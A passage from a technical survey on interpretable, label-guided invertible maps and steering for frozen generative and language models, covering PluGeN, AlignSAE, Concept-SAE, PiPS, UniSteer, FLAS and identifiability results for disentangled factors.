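| Turning the head | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.84 |

PluGeN's lead comes entirely from the smile attribute. Without it, InterFaceGAN averages 0.86 and PluGeN 0.84. PluGeN's flow leaves the other attributes unchanged more often, 80% of the time on average compared with 76% for InterFaceGAN. For most of these attributes, a straight line in the original representation works about as well as a flow.

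### Women with beards

On CelebA, Wołczyk and colleagues fitted PluGeN to a frozen VAE and requested two attributes at a time, in 20 combinations. They compared it with MSP, which trains the VAE and its attribute coordinates together, and with a conditional flow on the same frozen VAE, which is similar in principle to StyleFlow. They scored the results with a separate classifier.

| Edit accuracy | PluGeN | MSP | Conditional flow |
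|---|---|---|---|
| Women with beards | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Men with makeup | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Bald women | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Women without makeup | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Men without makeup | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| FID (lower is better) | 28.07 | 30.67 | 39.68 |

PluGeN and MSP have practically equal averages. This is still a good result for PluGeN, because it used a fixed VAE representation, while MSP could change the representation during training.

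Wołczyk and colleagues conclude that PluGeN is especially good at uncommon combinations and that the conditional flow works well only for common ones. The results for women with beards support this, as do those for men with makeup when PluGeN is compared with the conditional flow. For bald women, however, the conditional flow succeeded twice as often as PluGeN. The grading is also least reliable for rare combinations. As the paper acknowledges, a classifier trained on CelebA may use a beard as evidence that a face is male, so it could reject a good picture of a bearded woman.

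### What the model assumes to be independent

With complete labels, PluGeN's likelihood multiplies one term per attribute, each conditional on that attribute's label. This assumes that the factors are independent given the labels, but the labels themselves can be correlated. For example, a training set with no bearded women doesn't contradict the model. Esser and colleagues' prior makes the stronger assumption that the factors themselves are independent.

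PluGeN assumes that each attribute coordinate depends only on its own label, and that the style coordinates don't depend on any label. Among bearded faces, for example, the beard coordinate should have the same distribution for men and women. This makes editing simple, because a user can change the beard coordinate from −1 to 1 and keep the gender coordinate fixed.

If the data contain no bearded women, the corresponding region of the lens coordinates is empty. T⁻¹ still returns a representation for any point there, but no training example constrains it, so the result depends on how the flow extrapolates from bearded men and beardless women. In a two-dimensional test in Wielopolski's thesis, the data lacked one of the four combinations of two attributes. PluGeN placed the missing combination between the existing groups, while a conditional flow placed it more or less at random. This is encouraging,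 but a plane with four groups is much simpler than a space of faces.

Wołczyk and colleagues rely on the stronger assumption when they generate images by choosing all 40 CelebA labels independently, which can produce requests for someone both bald and blond. They used F1 to measure how well the images matched the requested labels. F1 combines false positives and false negatives and is 1 for a perfect match. PluGeN's score fell from 0.69 with label combinations from the test set to 0.44 with independently chosen labels, and the conditional flow's score fell from 0.49 to 0.29.

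Correlations also affect ordinary edits. Suwała and colleagues found that PluGeN added glasses when it made faces older. When they ranked faces by how strongly a classifier detected glasses, the rankings before and after age edits had a correlation of only 0.38. They suggest the cause is a lack of young people with glasses in the training data. Their version, PluGeN4Faces, adds a form of pair supervision by pulling together the style coordinates of video frames of the same person. This raised average edit accuracy from 86% to 90% and preserved identity slightly better, but the glasses correlation rose only to 0.39, and success at changing beards fell from 76% to 67%.

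PluGeN's performance also depends on the frozen model. Wołczyk and colleagues fitted PluGeN to β-VAEs with β from 0.5 to 16. F1 was highest at β = 1, at 0.66. It fell to 0.45 at β = 0.5 and to 0.53 at β = 16, where the VAE had lost much of its ability to reconstruct images. They infer that the flow cannot separate attributes unless the representation already has some structure.

### Molecules

Wołczyk and colleagues also applied PluGeN to a VAE that encodes molecules written as strings of characters. Its latent code has 100 numbers, and its training set had 250,000 commercially available compounds. They used three continuous labels, all of which a standard chemistry program can calculate:

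- logP, which describes how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water
- TPSA, the surface area of its polar parts, which is related to how easily it enters cells
- SAS, a score for how easy it is to synthesise

They set one property at a time to each of three target values (1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 for logP) and generated 25,000 molecules per target. Each distribution moved towards its target, with what the paper calls a slight discrepancy. They also gradually raised the logP coordinate of existing molecules to increase logP by 3, a thousandfold increase in the underlying ratio. The decoded molecules shown resemble the originals. The paper presents these results as plots and selected examples, so it is hard to judge how often an edit reaches its target or preserves the rest of the molecule.

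Impossible combinations are a more serious problem here than with faces. A molecule's structure determines all three properties, and some combinations may not exist, whereas an artist can draw a bearded woman. When the team fixed one property, they drew the other two independently, and they suggest that the resulting contradictions caused part of the discrepancy. LogP and SAS are correlated, but the sign is unclear because the paper's correlation table gives both 0.51 and −0.51. The team warns that changing these two properties separately may be impossible.

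### How many labels PluGeN used

PluGeN's experiments used far more labels than the "few" Adel and colleagues had in mind. The Face API labelled eight attributes for each image: gender, glasses, age, facial hair, expression, baldness, and two head angles. CelebA has 40 labels for each of its roughly 200,000 images.

Because PluGeN computes attributes from z instead of taking them as input, it can also learn from images with missing labels. The 2021 supplement gives the formula. If label i is unknown, the loss uses a mixture of the two Gaussians, weighted by how common each value is:

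p(c_i) = p₀ N(−1, σ₀²) + p₁ N(1, σ₁²)

The supplement leaves experiments with this formula to future work, but the longer version reports them. On CelebA, accuracy was nearly unchanged with 10 of the 40 labels per image, fell by about two percentage points with 5, and dropped to slightly above 50% with 1. On the StyleGAN faces, accuracy stayed stable even with one label out of eight. StyleFlow can't use partly labelled images, so the team trained it on a fully labelled subset. It performed normally with half the images but failed with an eighth of them.

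These tests show that PluGeN tolerates missing labels, but not that it can work with few labels in total. Five labels on each CelebA image would still be about a million labels, more than a person could supply. None of the experiments used only the few hundred that a person might supply.

### Flow editors after PluGeN

For a few years, researchers continued to build flows for frozen generators. *Flow Plugin Network for conditional generation* (2021) extended conditional flows beyond StyleGAN but still required the original attributes before an edit. *S²-Flow* (2022) let users edit a face by changing a map of its regions. *Semantic Latent Decomposition with Normalizing Flows for Face Editing* (2023) trained an encoder along with the flow to estimate the attributes.

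Most of the recent work on editing uses diffusion models, which don't provide such a convenient vector. They generate an image over many steps, which makes meaningful properties hard to separate in their latent space, according to *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025). It calculates directions for age, gender and smiling from the model's own weights, with no labels or extra training. *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (2025) also finds editing directions without collecting data or adding another space. *FLUID* (2025) searches for directions in the features at the narrowest part of the diffusion network, and uses them to change a person's identity while keeping attributes such as expression. All three look for directions in the frozen model rather than using an invertible map.

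In image editing, "flow" can now also mean the image generator itself, which transforms noise into an image along a continuous path. In *SplitFlow* (2025) and *On Exact Editing of Flow-Based Diffusion Models* (2025), which use the word this way, the user describes the change in words, and the method steers the image towards the new description. Neither method produces a coordinate for the attribute. *SCFlow* (2025) is closer in aim because it trains a flow to separate style from content.

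Bender and colleagues' 2026 method keeps PluGeN's design of one coordinate per labelled attribute but replaces the flow with a rotation.

Alharthi, Aldarmaki and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation*, identify a source of editing error that an exact inverse can't remove. If an autoencoder decodes a representation and then encodes the resulting image, it generally gets a slightly different representation, so details can drift with every round of editing. They added a penalty for this difference when training a VAE, then used that VAE in a diffusion model that edits images from written instructions. The edited images stayed closer to the originals on all three benchmarks, with average feature similarity rising from 0.816 to 0.864 on one but only from 0.780 to 0.782 on another. The penalty changes the autoencoder's weights, so someone who has to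 leave the model frozen can't use it.

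## Label-guided maps for language models and large vision models

PluGeN could edit a whole face through one vector of 512 numbers. A large language model has no such vector, because it computes a separate representation for every token at every layer. Most attempts to give large models named coordinates have kept either the exact inverse or the labels, but not both. The clearest exception uses a language model small enough to encode a sentence as a single vector.

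### Flows on a sentence code

*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) extends the work first published in *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks*. The frozen network is a text autoencoder in which BERT encodes a sentence and GPT-2 decodes it. A flow built from coupling layers maps the sentence code to lens coordinates.

The sentences are short scientific explanations, such as "animals require oxygen for survival". Each label combines a word with its grammatical role, which an automatic labeller finds. In this example, "animals" has the role ARG0, roughly the one who acts, and "require" is the predicate, so the labels are ARG0-animal and PRED-require. Zhang also created extra training sentences by averaging the codes of two sentences with the same label, randomly varying the result, and decoding it. Zhang kept only the outputs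 in which the labeller still found that label.

For a sentence z in cluster k, such as ARG0-animal, the flow T has the target

T(z) ~ N(μ_k, 1 − σ²)

where μ_k is the centre of the cluster and σ² is 0.6, which leaves a variance of 0.4. PluGeN's loss looks similar, but PluGeN places its two Gaussians along one coordinate per attribute. In Zhang's flow, a label shifts the centre of the whole vector. It therefore names a region of the space, and no single coordinate stands for "animal".

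To edit a sentence, a user picks a second sentence with the desired content, follows a straight line between the two in lens coordinates, and decodes points along the way. Between "humans require freshwater for survival" and "animals require food to survive", every sentence from the label-trained flow kept the verb "require". Optimus, a VAE built from the same two language models, dropped the verb in one intermediate sentence, "humans eat plants for food". In a test on 200 sentence pairs with the same word in the same role, the label-trained flow also kept that word in its role more often, especially when it was the predicate.

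The clusters became only slightly easier to tell apart. A support vector machine identified which of four words filled ARG0 with 97.0% accuracy from Optimus's codes, 97.2% from a flow trained without labels and 98.0% from the label-trained flow. For predicates, the figures were 90.2%, 90.5% and 91.0%. Optimus is not the frozen autoencoder, so this comparison doesn't isolate what the flow added. On a measure of how smoothly meaning changes along a path, the frozen autoencoder scored 0.259, the flow trained without labels 0.251 and the label-trained flow 0.282, so the improvement on this measure came from the labels.

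Zhang also reports an "invertibility ratio", the share of 100 points that still had the right role and word after the program mapped them back and decoded them. For ARG0, it ranged from 86% to 100% with the label-trained flow. The name is misleading because a coupling flow has an exact inverse whatever this ratio is, and a low value could come from the text decoder or the labeller.

### AlignSAE: one slot per concept

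A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a representation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and approximately reconstructs the original from them. Ordinary SAEs learn without labels, so a concept the user cares about may be spread over many features. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserves one feature, or slot, for each labelled concept and leaves the rest free.

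They tested this on GPT-2, after fine-tuning it on biographies of 1,000 invented people and then freezing it. The concepts were six things a question could ask about: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The SAE reads h, the 768 numbers at the last token of the question, just before GPT-2 starts to answer:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here z contains six slots and 10,000 free features, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The loss has five terms:

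L = L_rec + 0.001 L_sparse + L_align + 0.01 L_ind + 0.5 L_value

- L_rec is the squared difference between h and ĥ.
- L_sparse pushes most features towards zero.
- L_align turns the six slot values into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the relation the question asks about.
- L_ind penalises covariance between the slots and the free features, to stop the free features from duplicating the slots.
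- L_value trains a small network to predict the first token of the answer from the correct slot.

Training runs for 100 epochs without concept labels, then for 500 with the full loss. When Yang and colleagues skipped the first stage, the reconstruction error rose by 61%, but the slots matched the relations about as well as before.

#### One-step recall

At layer 6 of GPT-2 (counting from zero), the most active slot was the correct one for every test question worded like the training questions, and for 91% of questions with new wording. At layer 0, it was correct for 24% of questions with familiar wording, not far above the 17% expected by chance.

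To test control, the team added a slot's decoder column v_j to the representation:

h′ = h + αv_j

For example, they asked for a person's birth date, added the university direction, and counted a success only if GPT-2 named that person's actual university. At layer 6, this worked 54% of the time with α = 1, 85% with α = 2 and 23% with α = 10. The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but the results tables give 84.7%. The lower figure is probably right, because the error analysis lists 154 failures in about 1,000 swaps. In three quarters of those failures, GPT-2 gave a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the name of a different university.

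Removing one loss term at a time shows that reading a concept and controlling it are different achievements:

| Term removed | Right slot, new wording | Successful swaps at best α |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| Alignment | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Independence | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Value | 17.2% | 72.0% |

Without the independence term, the slots usually identified the relation but hardly changed the answers. Without the value term, the slots identified the relation no better than chance, but their directions switched the answer 72% of the time at a very high strength (α = 100).

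The reported value loss doesn't support Yang and colleagues' claim that the value term guarantees each slot predicts the concept's actual value. In the run for which they list the separate losses, it was 3.4, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for the correct first token. A slot is a single number, so it could hardly identify one university among hundreds. More likely, the slot indicates which kind of fact the question asks for, and GPT-2's later layers retrieve the fact.

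The slots are also less separate than one would expect from the perfect matching. Their mutual information gap (MIG), which compares the two most informative slots for each concept, averaged 0.173. It would be about 0.93 if each slot switched on for exactly one of six equally common relations. The matching can still be perfect because the right slot can be the highest every time even if the others also vary with the relation.

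#### Two-step recall

The harder test used 20 relations, 100,000 free features, and questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" GPT-2 had to write the mentor's name first and then the classmate's. The right slot was always the most active at both steps, but swapping relations succeeded at most 7.86% of the time, compared with 2.7% for an SAE trained without labels.

According to the team, the second answer depends on attention to all the earlier tokens, so changing one position in one layer can't redirect the whole computation. A linear classifier also identified the relation from h almost perfectly. The information was therefore easy to read before the SAE rearranged it, and even reading it perfectly wasn't enough to control the second answer.

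During GPT-2's training on this task, the correct slot was the most active 38% of the time after 10 epochs and 100% of the time after 40. This rise came well before GPT-2's accuracy on new questions improved, so a concept may be readable long before the network can use it to answer correctly.

Yang and colleagues also tried 91 relations from a public knowledge base. The slots were right for 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of questions with new wording or people. They report no swaps for this larger set.

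### The cost of approximate reconstruction

If a user edits a slot in an SAE and the model's answer changes, part of that change may come from the reconstruction error, h − ĥ.

AlignSAE's main procedure avoids this by adding a direction to the original h. But an appendix describes a different procedure, which changes the slots, decodes them and passes on the result, including the error. The success rates are hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced them.

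The reported reconstruction errors are also unclear. The error is 0.074 at layer 6, about 1,100 times the error at layer 0, but one formula in the paper averages the squared error over the 768 coordinates and another sums it. Even if 0.074 is the average, it is hard to interpret without the scale of h. It is negligible if the coordinates have a variance of 10, but if their variance is 0.074, the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean.

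It would be more useful to report the error as a share of the variance of h, and to run the network on unedited reconstructions and report how often the answers change and how much the loss changes. Yang and colleagues did part of this, and found that the unedited reconstruction made GPT-2 better at predicting the text of held-out questions and answers. A faithful reconstruction would have left the predictions unchanged, so the effects of edits need to be compared with the unedited reconstruction as well as with the original network.

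A user can also store the error and add it back after an edit that changes z to z′:

h′ = W_d z′ + b_d + (h − ĥ)

If z′ = z, this returns exactly h. The stored error works somewhat like a residual factor, but nobody has checked what it contains. It may include information about the concept the user is editing.

### Labels from other models

Yang and colleagues knew which relation each question was about because they had written the question templates. Photographs don't come with such labels, so *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gets them from two other models. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, predicts whether a concept such as "beard" is present, and a segmentation model produces a mask marking where it is. If the first model predicts that the concept is absent, the program blanks the mask.

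The method was attached to two frozen image networks, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/32. For each concept, an encoder predicts a presence score between 0 and 1 and a mask. A decoder multiplies the two and uses the result to estimate the network's features. A second encoder and decoder, with 36 free features, then learn to estimate the part of the network's features that the concepts don't capture.

Ding and colleagues call this representation "fully invertible", meaning only that a trained decoder maps the concepts back to approximate features. The design doesn't prevent two different feature maps from getting the same scores, masks and free features, in which case no decoder could recover both. They also describe the concept and free parts as orthogonal, although none of the published loss terms enforces this.

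The paper reports the ratio of the concept decoder's error on the background to its error on the face. This ratio was between 1.40 and 1.47 at three ResNet layers, compared with about 1.0 for an earlier method, which is evidence that the facial concepts mainly describe faces. But the ratio can't show how much of the representation the method preserves, because it would be the same if both errors were ten times larger, and the paper gives no overall reconstruction error.

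The editing test used faces whose gender the network had misclassified. The team raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men classified as women, and lowered both to 0 for women classified as men. This corrected many of the predictions, so the later layers respond to the edited features. The test doesn't show that a low beard score caused the original mistake, because the team always moved the scores towards the answer they knew was right. They also report no comparison with unedited reconstructions, and reconstruction alone might have changed some predictions.

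A detector based on the uncertainty of the concept scores identified adversarial images with an AUC between 0.87 and 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it beat six older detectors in all four comparisons. The team attributes this to attacks making the scores more uncertain, but on ImageNet the attack made them less uncertain at the first ViT layer, where entropy fell from 0.225 to 0.171. All of these tests used one simple kind of attack.

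Labels from other models are easy to get, but the lens also learns their mistakes. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels could impose a mistaken interpretation on the network, and expect the problem to shrink as labelling models improve. Consistent mistakes matter more than random ones. If the labeller reports a beard whenever a face has a strong jaw, the lens will learn jaws under the name "beard". A test with the same labeller, like PluGeN's with the Face API, would miss this, but checking a sample by hand would catch it. The masks are also limiting, because they suit localized objects better than abstract properties or textures spread over the whole image.

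### Rotations with an exact inverse

An orthogonal map keeps the exact inverse and takes little compute, even for a large layer. Concept whitening, a 2020 method for image classifiers, removes the correlations between a layer's coordinates, then uses labels to choose a rotation that makes certain axes respond to example images of particular concepts. Because it also trains the network, it is more a forerunner of the lens than an example of one.

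Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), in *PiPS*, leave the network frozen and use no concept labels. They work on segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. The last step in such a network is often a linear classifier with weights W, applied at each position. PiPS rotates both the features and the weights by an orthogonal matrix M:

z* = zM

W* = WM

The two rotations cancel, so the class scores don't change. To keep M orthogonal during training, the team computes it as exp(A − Aᵀ), which is a rotation for any square matrix A.

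The standard segmentation score, which measures overlap between predicted and true regions, was 85.70% before and after. Two earlier methods, which build the explanation into the network and train it from scratch, scored almost six points below the ordinary network they were based on.

PiPS has no labels to guide its choice of rotation, so it favors coordinates whose activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. To explain a prediction, it shows patches from training images that strongly activate the same coordinate, and the viewer works out what they have in common. A coordinate might turn out to respond to wheels, for example, even though it was not trained to detect them. The preference for small regions also makes PiPS less likely to find coordinates for factors such as lighting, which affect the whole image.

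Adamczyk and colleagues asked 26 people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. The average rating was 3.56 for whether the patches shared a coherent theme, 3.60 for whether their feature was visible in the image, and 3.15 for similarity to the image. These scores are modest, and the study includes no ratings for the unrotated coordinates.

The team says PiPS mainly suits networks that end in a linear classifier. That limit comes from rotating the classifier's weights, and multiplying by Mᵀ before the next layer removes it, so a rotation can be used anywhere in a network. The labelled rotation of Bender and colleagues shows that a map can use labels and still have an exact inverse. Other methods choose the rotation by intervening on the network and looking for directions that change its output in the expected way.

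### Flows that follow a written description

Much recent work on language models aims at steering, which means changing the representation while the model generates text in order to change that text. The simplest method averages the representations of examples with some trait, subtracts the average for examples without it, and adds a multiple of the resulting vector to each token's representation. Each trait requires a new vector. Two methods from 2026 replace these vectors with one flow that takes a written description as input.

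Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, learn what a frozen model's representations look like under descriptions such as "Be concise and harmless". Training mixes a real representation a₁ with random noise a₀:

a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t a₁

A network v takes a_t, the time t and the description c as input, and learns to predict the direction a₁ − a₀. Following v from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into a representation that fits the description, and following it backwards reverses this. To edit a representation, UniSteer follows v partway back under a description of the current text, then forward again under the desired description.

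StyleFlow edits faces in much the same way, and UniSteer shares its limits. UniSteer has no coordinate that stands for "concise", and it needs a suitable description of the starting point.

The training data came from about 270,000 examples. Shi and colleagues compared UniSteer with a fixed vector on three models:

| | Personality traits | Truthful, informative answers | Written concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
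| Llama-3.2-1B, fixed vector | 67.3 | 65.3 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, UniSteer | 72.0 | 68.0 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fixed vector | 28.0 | 56.7 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, UniSteer | 77.7 | 71.4 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed vector | 80.7 | 81.5 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UniSteer | 81.8 | 90.8 | 0.68 |

UniSteer beat the fixed vector throughout, though its lead on personality traits nearly disappeared for the largest model. Other learned methods beat UniSteer on truthfulness for both smaller models and on written concepts for Llama. The personality score leaves out incoherent answers, so it doesn't penalise a method for producing them. When a prompt contained ten constraints, UniSteer raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 10.4% to 13.1%.

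UniSteer can also classify text. It runs a representation partway back through the flow and then forward again under the same description, measures how far the result is from the original, and picks the description with the smallest error. On a test of toxic language, this was 80% to 85% accurate. An exact flow would return to its starting point under every description, so the differences in error must come from the numerical solver. For example, if the velocity equals the current value and the solver takes steps of 0.1, one step back takes 1 to 0.9 and one step forward takes 0.9 to 0.99, leaving an error of 0.01. The classifier apparently works because the solver's error is smaller under a description that fits, so it depends on the inverse being inexact.

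#### From unsteered to steered

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, skip the noise. Their method, FLAS, moves the representation h directly towards a steered version in N small steps:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, t_k, c)

T sets the strength, and N is usually 3. If v depends only on the description c, the steps add up to T · v(c), which is an ordinary steering vector. In general, v also depends on the current representation and the time, so it can change direction between steps and treat each token differently. Training uses the usual next-token prediction loss on texts that show the desired concept. A further penalty keeps different concepts from sharing one direction.

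This design doesn't guarantee an inverse, because each step is a residual block with no limit on how steeply v can change. Steering doesn't require one, since nobody needs to undo the edit.

Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. For concepts absent from training, FLAS averaged 1.015 on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, compared with 0.762 for asking for the concept in the prompt. On the nine-billion-parameter version, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. For concepts in the training data, FLAS scored 1.025 on the smaller model and 1.185 on the larger one, compared with 0.178 and 0.322 for fixed vectors fitted separately to each concept.

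The learned paths curve. In ten-step paths, the later steps pointed in similar directions (cosines above 0.7), but the early steps differed in direction from the later ones (cosines below 0.25). The total changes to different tokens also differed in direction, with an average cosine of 0.29. The team infers that earlier assumptions about the geometry of representations may be incomplete.

The variation between tokens is reasonable evidence against adding the same vector everywhere. The path's curvature is weaker evidence about the language model, because the next-token loss depends only on where the path ends. More steps also give the flow more computation, which could explain why three steps scored 1.015 and one step scored 0.837.

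#### Why better steering is not an explanation

Unlike a lens, FLAS does not give a value for each factor on an ordinary, unedited input. It also adds a network of 98 million parameters to the smaller Gemma model, and this network may produce the desired text by pushing the representation into states that the model seldom reaches on its own. Prompting steers the nine-billion-parameter model almost as well as FLAS, but a successful prompt does not show how the model represents the concept.

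Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can score both how understandable their features are and how well they steer the model. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) scored 90 autoencoders on both and found a rank correlation of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder in a random pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation fell to around zero when the researchers first selected the features that steered best.

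## How far side information determines the factors

Two people can fit lenses to the same frozen network, reach the same likelihood and still get different coordinates. One lens may have a coordinate for stroke thickness, while the other has one that mixes thickness and slant. Only the first lets a user edit thickness without changing slant. A problem is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one solution, apart from harmless differences such as the order and scale of the coordinates. Fitting a lens by likelihood alone is not an identifiable problem.

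### Rotating a Gaussian

Suppose a lens has two coordinates, thickness t and slant s, which follow a standard Gaussian:

p(t, s) = (1/2π) exp(−(t² + s²)/2)

The density depends only on the distance from the centre. Now rotate the coordinates by 45°:

a = (t + s)/√2

b = (s − t)/√2

A digit with t = 1 and s = 2 moves to a = 2.12 and b = 0.71. Its squared distance from the centre is 5 in both systems, so its density is the same, and a rotation leaves the Jacobian term unchanged. The rotated lens therefore gives every example the same likelihood as the original, and more unlabelled data can't help us choose between them. But raising a by 1 raises both thickness and slant by 0.71.

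A rotation of N coordinates has N(N − 1)/2 free angles, or 2,016 for a representation of 64 numbers. A flexible lens has even more freedom because it can turn each circle around the centre by a different angle, which bends straight lines into spirals but leaves the Gaussian unchanged.

### What one label adds

Suppose people also label each digit as thick or thin, and the true probability of "thick" is 1/(1 + e^(−2t)). A linear readout like ILVM's can learn this from the original lens with weights of 2 on t and 0 on s. In the rotated lens, t equals (a − b)/√2, so weights of 1.41 on a and −1.41 on b give the same predictions. The label therefore determines the direction in which thickness increases but doesn't make that direction a coordinate.

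To do that, the readout has to use a single coordinate. With two coordinates, the other one must then be slant, up to sign. With 64, the remaining 63 can still rotate among themselves, which leaves 1,953 of the 2,016 angles free. Even ten labelled factors, each with its own coordinate, leave 1,431 angles free.

If the lens can be nonlinear, one label may not even determine what happens when a user edits the labelled coordinate. For example, with a third factor, width w, a lens could keep t but rotate s and w by 45° for every unit of thickness. At any given thickness this is an ordinary rotation, so the Gaussian still fits and the thickness readout is still perfect. But if a user takes a digit with t = 0, s = 1 and w = 0 and raises t to 2 while holding the other two lens coordinates fixed, the slant falls to 0 and the width rises to 1. Checking how well t predicts thickness would not reveal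 this problem.

Image pairs leave a similar ambiguity in the factors. The pair loss of Esser and colleagues depends only on lengths and distances within each group of coordinates, so rotating all the digit coordinates together doesn't change it. The 12 digit coordinates of their autoencoder lens therefore have no individual meaning.

### The impossibility result

The problem extends beyond Gaussians. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any distribution with a density over two or more independent coordinates, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. So if a model with separate factors explains the images, another with completely mixed factors explains them equally well, and a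 method that uses only the images can't distinguish the two.

This works even when the distribution isn't round, as with a uniform distribution over a square. If we convert each coordinate to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back, the result fills the same square evenly, but each new coordinate mixes the original two.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so real images and networks might still have structure that favours the right coordinates. To test this, the team trained more than 12,000 models, using six unsupervised methods on seven sets of synthetic images. The random seed and the settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. Some models disentangled the factors well, but the team found no reliable way to identify them without labels.

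### A few labels

In a follow-up study, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four synthetic datasets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred images is 0.01% of the largest dataset and 0.5% of the smallest. They found that a small number of labels was enough to pick out the well-disentangled models.

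One study first used labels only to choose among trained models. Two standard scores, MIG and DCI Disentanglement, ranked the models similarly on 100 labelled images and on a test set of 10,000. Adding a simple supervised loss during training worked even better, again with as few as 100 labelled images.

Model selection also worked almost as well when the team grouped each factor's labels into at most five values or replaced 10% of the labels with random ones. Labelling only two of the factors did more harm, though the scores remained useful. The team therefore advises labelling many factors coarsely instead of a few precisely.

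The SAP score, which relies on trained classifiers, ranked models less reliably with only 100 labelled examples. One dataset has 183 types of car, so 100 images can't include every type. A lens that has to learn a category with many values would face the same shortage.

These numbers are encouraging for lenses but don't transfer directly. The models learned their representations from scratch, whereas a lens can only use the information that remains in a frozen network's representation. The images were also synthetic, with a short and complete list of factors, and in the main setting each labelled image came with a value for every factor.

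### Pairs with unknown changes

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, developed a theory of when weaker supervision guarantees separate factors. They covered labels on some factors, pairs of examples that match in a factor, and pairs that a person ranks by a factor. Their approach to pairs requires knowing which factors each pair shares.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, dropped that requirement. They proved that it is enough to know how many factors differ between the two images, provided that

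- the factors are independent and continuous,
- a smooth, invertible function turns them into images, and
- for every factor, two pairs will sometimes have that factor, and no other, in common among the things they share.

The last condition isolates each factor. If one pair shares shape and colour and another shares shape and size, shape is the only factor shared in both pairs. Given unlimited pairs, any model that reproduces their distribution must then give each factor its own coordinate, up to order and a one-to-one rescaling.

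In practice, even the number of factors that change between the two images is usually unknown. The method compares the images' codes coordinate by coordinate, sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences, and averages the two codes on coordinates whose difference falls below it. In a comparison of 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained without supervision, the models trained on pairs had consistently better disentanglement, and they did best when few factors changed.

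They also gave an older method correct but incomplete information, naming one factor that had changed when others had changed too. The method's results got worse, especially on datasets with many factors. The lens of Esser and colleagues could have a similar problem. If photographs of the same species also tend to share a background, the species group will represent both species and background.

### Frozen encoders with linear factors

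All of those studies trained the representation. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, asked what a user can recover from a frozen encoder with no labels at all. They assume that the representation is a linear mixture of the true factors c:

z = Dc

where D is an invertible matrix, so there are as many factors as coordinates. The task is to find a matrix M such that Mz equals c, up to order and scale.

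Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the values are uncorrelated. It recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie along perpendicular directions in z. Leemann and colleagues think the factors' directions are unlikely to be perpendicular in practice.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. It allows any invertible D, but requires independent factors, at most one of which may be Gaussian. Suppose two factors fill a square evenly. Rotating the square by 45° gives a diamond, where a point at the far right corner must have a height of zero. The diamond's two coordinates therefore depend on each other, and only the original axes (in either order) give independent coordinates. A round Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so ICA cannot identify the original axes.

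In the impossibility result, no method could recover the factors from the square because the maps could be nonlinear. ICA works on the square because it allows only linear maps. A flexible lens with a Gaussian prior loses this advantage, since it can reshape the square into a round cloud and then rotate the cloud freely.

#### Factors that depend on each other

To find dependent factors, Leemann and colleagues use how the factors affect pixels instead of how their values are distributed. Their method, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), requires that a small change in each factor affect a different set of pixels, as when one factor changes a bird's wing and another its head. The encoder must also ignore any pixel change that no factor could cause. DMA then looks for a matrix M whose output coordinates are each sensitive to different pixels.

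Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) allows different factors to affect the same pixels, but their patterns of change must be orthogonal (their dot product is zero). The relative strength of the factors' effects must also vary from image to image. The paper's example is a sky split into left and right halves. If both halves always affect the pixels equally strongly, a split into upper and lower halves fits just as well.

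Both criteria identify the factors up to order and scale, whatever their distribution. The team first confirmed this on two artificial datasets. In one, three bars changed shade and a fourth moved, and only DMA recovered the factors perfectly. In the other, a single bar changed colour, width and position, and only IMA recovered them perfectly.

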